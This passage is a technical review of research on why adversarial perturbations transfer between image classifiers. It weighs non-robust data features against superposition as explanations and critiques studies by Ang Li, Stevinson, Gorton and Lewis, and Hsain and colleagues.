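| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

Ang Li and colleagues count a feature as truly useful only if it works for every learning method, so they judge it by its worst score. Non-robust features do badly by that standard, and they call them shortcuts that belong to one way of learning. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to the training pictures of one class so that a network learns to associate the mark with that class.

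The comparison with a backdoor is overstated. A backdoor mark doesn't appear in ordinary photographs, so a network that had learned only the mark would do no better than guessing on them. The supervised network trained on the non-robust CIFAR-10 set reached 91% of its normal accuracy on ordinary photographs, so it learned features that occur in those photographs and predict their class.

The patterns were still of some use to the other methods. A ratio of 0.307 on CIFAR-10 is better than guessing as long as the method's normal accuracy is above 33%. In the paper, a contrastive network classified ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with 78.5% accuracy, and 0.433 of that would be 34%, more than three times chance. Some of that accuracy could come from leaked robust features, because the starting pictures were random and their visible content didn't oppose the labels.

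The low scores also have a simpler explanation. Suppose a picture of a dog has an imperceptible change towards "frog". To fill in a hidden patch or remove noise, a network needs to represent the dog, but nothing in its training favours keeping the faint change. The linear layer comes later and can use only the information that the network has kept. Contrastive learning may even train the network to ignore the change, since cropping and recolouring alter fine detail. In the robust set, the informative pattern is the visible content, which every method's training favours keeping. The experiment therefore shows that label-free methods extract little of the faint signal from these pictures, but the signal may still be in the data.

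The methods also differed in architecture. Masked modelling used a transformer, diffusion used a U-Net, and the other two used ResNets, so only the contrastive results separate the effect of the training method from that of the architecture.

A further experiment in the same paper fits the idea that each method selects its own patterns. The researchers computed perturbations on networks trained without labels, using each method's own training objective, and repeated the training on relabelled images. When they started from random photographs, a new network trained by the same method as the source reached 41.8% accuracy for contrastive learning, 32.8% for masked modelling and 39.4% for diffusion. Networks trained by any other method reached between 9.3% and 22.2%, compared with 10% for guessing. When they started from noise, the gap nearly vanished in one case, where perturbations from masked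 modelling gave 21.7% accuracy for a contrastive network and 22.2% for a masked one.

Perturbations from a contrastive network, trained without class labels, contained patterns that predict the class of real photographs. Networks trained with supervision learned relatively little from them. The most natural reading is that photographs contain several families of predictive patterns, and that two networks share a family when they learn in similar ways.

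### Transfer between training methods

Ang Li and colleagues found the same division in attacks. Adversarial examples from a supervised ResNet-50 transferred well to two supervised networks with other architectures, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3, but poorly to a contrastive network with the same ResNet-50 architecture. In this comparison, the training method mattered more than the architecture. Most of the targeted attacks by Springer and colleagues failed on CLIP, which also has an unusual training method, since it learns from image descriptions.

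These attacks were untargeted, and some of the weak transfer came from the attack itself. With a limit of 4/255, an attack on the full contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. Removing the random cropping and an extra output layer from the attack lowered accuracy to 59.8%. A simpler attack that pushes the hidden values away from their original position lowered it to 33.2%, and a direct attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. The paper therefore calls the distinction between methods "not absolute".

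Ilyas and colleagues had found that ordinary training on robust pictures produces a fairly robust network. Ang Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and tested the network with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks that is harder to evade than PGD. Within an L2 limit of 0.5, accuracy was 15.7% under PGD but only 3.7% under AutoAttack. If the pictures contained only robust features, most of the network's fragility must have come from training. But the pictures may also have contained non-robust features, because the network used to make them was itself only partly robust.

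*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) treats the 2023 result as a challenge to extending the features account beyond supervised learning. *Natural Jammers* (2026) points out that the 2023 paper examined only deliberately perturbed pictures, as did a 2021 study which found that only some non-robust features drive adversarial predictions. *Natural Jammers* identifies a set of unaltered test pictures that robust models classify better than standard ones, and attributes the standard models' errors on these pictures to non-robust features. If that is right, these features affect predictions on ordinary photographs without an attacker, and a pattern that helps on average can still cause errors on particular pictures.

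### How overlapping storage could produce transfer

Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, offers a different explanation of agreement on a wrong class. In a space with m dimensions, at most m directions can all be at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with existing ones. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩

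where aⱼ is how active feature j really is, vⱼ is the unit-length direction that represents it, and the sum is over all other features. The sum is interference. In ordinary pictures few features are active at once, so interference stays small, but an attacker can activate the features that make it large.

A made-up example shows how this could cause a targeted transfer. Suppose the directions for "cat" and "ship" have an overlap of 0.5, and "dog" is at right angles to both. A picture has 1 unit of dog evidence, 0.9 of cat and none of ship. The network's readings are 1 for dog and 0.9 for cat, so it classifies the picture as "dog". An attacker adds 0.3 units of ship evidence. The cat reading rises to 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.05, and the network classifies the picture as "cat", although ships are unrelated to cats and the picture still contains more evidence for dog than for anything else. A second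 network with the same overlap makes the same mistake. If the second network's overlap were −0.5, its cat reading would fall to 0.75 and it would still classify the picture as "dog".

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), a revised version of their 2025 paper, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this mechanism in an artificial task. Each number in an input is evidence for one of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. A network must pass this information through a layer with m dimensions. Because the rule is known, the researchers could recompute the correct answer after every perturbation and count only real errors.

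When m equalled k, the network stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts at each perturbation size produced no adversarial examples. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. With fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and they looked as the theory predicts. To raise class c above class b, the most efficient attack changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to

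⟨vᵢ, v_c − v_b⟩

The perturbations that PGD found had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with this prediction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of about 0.

### Does superposition remove the need for a signal in the data?

The transfer results depended on correlations in the data. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When Stevinson and colleagues linked classes in pairs, 33% transferred. When they placed the classes in a ring, with neighbours often active together, nearly every network learned the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. They also prove that two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same most efficient attacks.

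These rates count any wrong answer, although networks with the same arrangement should usually choose the same wrong class too. More importantly, evidence for one class in the ring carries information about its neighbours. Transfer was high only where the data contained such relationships, so the experiment doesn't show that networks agree strongly when the overlapping evidence is uninformative.

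In the cat and ship example, the formula implies that for every unit of cat evidence the most efficient attack towards "cat" adds, it also removes one unit of dog evidence and adds half a unit of ship evidence. Because the perturbation contains some real evidence for cats, a new network trained on it could learn something true about them, though it could also learn to treat ship evidence as evidence for cats. Perturbations can therefore contain a useful signal even under superposition, so the success of relabelled training doesn't refute it.

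Classes other than the original and the target contribute a larger share of an attack's effect when there are more classes per dimension. If 90 class directions are spread evenly over 30 dimensions, the formula implies that the other 88 classes contribute about two-thirds of the effect. With as many dimensions as classes, they contribute nothing.

The results for image classifiers are therefore important, since a CIFAR-10 network has ten classes and usually hundreds of dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. For each attack, they compared how far the perturbation pushed each uninvolved class with how far the overlaps between class directions predicted it would. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. In a network without the narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14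 when the hidden values effectively varied along 29 dimensions, and it rose to 0.79 when strong weight decay reduced that number to 6.

Part of the high correlation is almost automatic, because with only two dimensions, any perturbation that moves the hidden values from one class towards another must also move them relative to every other class in a nearly fixed way. The correlation therefore shows that overlap determines an attack's side effects, but not that overlap made the attack possible. In the networks closest to ordinary ones, overlap explained little even of the side effects. Overlap could still matter in earlier layers, which the comparison doesn't measure, and on ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 has 1,000 classes and 512 dimensions.

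The overlaps were similar in networks with different starting weights, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, ended up close together. So even on this account, the agreement between networks comes partly from the data, though the fragility comes from the network. The same feature can be robust if a network stores it separately and fragile if it overlaps with others, whereas under the 2019 definition robustness depends only on the feature, the data and the perturbation limit. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and as a complement to other explanations.

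Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to store more of them in superposition, and vulnerability rose, apart from one dip. With an attack designed for this kind of network, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average overlap between features was about twice as large in a non-robust network as in a robust one.

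Gorton and Lewis have only indirect evidence from real networks, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a ResNet-18. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's hidden values using a few active features at a time. The approximations were more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They see no other likely cause. But the features account predicts the same result, because a robust network uses fewer non-robust features, leaving fewer for an autoencoder to capture. In the later layers, adversarial pictures also activated up to four times as many features as ordinary ones. This fits both accounts too, since an attack on many faint predictive patterns would also activate more features.

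They explain transfer by proposing that networks tend to overlap features that rarely occur together, so different networks overlap the same ones. They explain relabelled training by proposing that perturbations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". They tested neither proposal. With the second, they also accept much of the features account, because they attribute the new network's accuracy to something that is useful in ordinary pictures.

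### Classifiers with hand-designed features

A receiving model that doesn't learn its own features can't have acquired the same accidental features as a neural network. If targeted perturbations transferred to it, that would favour the view that the shared features belong to the data. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, attacked such models, but with untargeted perturbations. They perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures to raise a VGG-16's loss on the true class, then gave them to classifiers that use histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed method that divides a picture into small cells and records the directions of the edges in each one.

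The table gives the results for their basic configuration with a limit of 4/255. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that best separates the classes, and the kernel version allows curved boundaries.

| Classifier | Held-out pictures | Training pictures | Single-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
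| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| Kernel SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% |

Hsain and colleagues compare the last two columns with the second and conclude that hand-designed features give no protection. But they attacked the pictures they had trained the classifiers on. The kernel SVM had largely memorised these, with an accuracy of 74.3% on them and 33.4% on held-out pictures. The single-step attack reduced its accuracy to 31.0%, which is close to the held-out figure. Almost any change that made the training pictures unfamiliar might have had a similar effect.

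The linear SVM gives better evidence because it had memorised very little, and its accuracy still fell from 42.0% to 27.4%. This fall might not require a signal from the VGG-16, though, because slight noise in smooth areas of a picture, such as the sky, can change the edge directions that the method records. The paper reports no test with random noise of the same size, which would show how much of the fall comes from the direction of the perturbation rather than from adding noise at all.

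The single-step attack did more damage than PGD for every classifier and configuration, although PGD is far stronger against the VGG-16 itself. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD exploits high-level features specific to the VGG-16. Another possible explanation is that the single-step attack adds more noise, because it changes almost every value by the full amount. At 8/255, the paper reports an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between original and altered pictures, but changes of that size should leave the similarity above 0.99 for a typical photograph. The perturbations or the similarity calculation may therefore differ from what the paper describes.

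Targeted attacks on held-out pictures, with random noise as a control, would make this a much better test. If a linear classifier that uses edge directions predicted the attacker's chosen class far more often than chance, it would be hard to attribute the transfer to a quirk of neural network training.

### Perturbations that transfer but don't teach

Researchers could separate the two explanations within neural networks by modifying Nakkiran's attack, which pushes one ResNet-18 towards the target class while keeping ten others at the original class. The new attack would push a group of supervised ResNets towards the target and keep a group of differently trained networks, such as contrastive networks and transformers, at the original class. If it worked, the perturbations would transfer to new supervised ResNets but not to the other kinds of network, and would contain mainly features that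 supervised ResNets share because of how they learn.

Training new networks on the perturbed pictures, labelled with their random targets, would then show whether those patterns predict anything. If the new networks classified ordinary photographs well above chance, the patterns would belong to the data, and the other networks would just not use them. If accuracy stayed near chance (10%) despite a high targeted transfer rate, the networks would share a quirk with no predictive value.

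The result would be easier to interpret if the new networks included some non-ResNet designs trained with labels, in case ResNets tend to associate a useless fragile pattern with a useful visible one, as in Goh's mixture. It would also help to include a comparison set of standard PGD perturbations with the same targeted transfer rate, so that weaker perturbations couldn't explain low accuracy.

The artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues would allow an even cleaner version, because the meaning of every input number is known. An experimenter could delete the evidence for the original and target classes from each perturbation, then enlarge the remaining evidence, which concerns only unrelated classes, until it fools the source network again. Superposition predicts that these perturbations will still transfer between networks with the same arrangement. If the remaining evidence is uninformative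 about the target, a new network trained on them should do no better than guessing.
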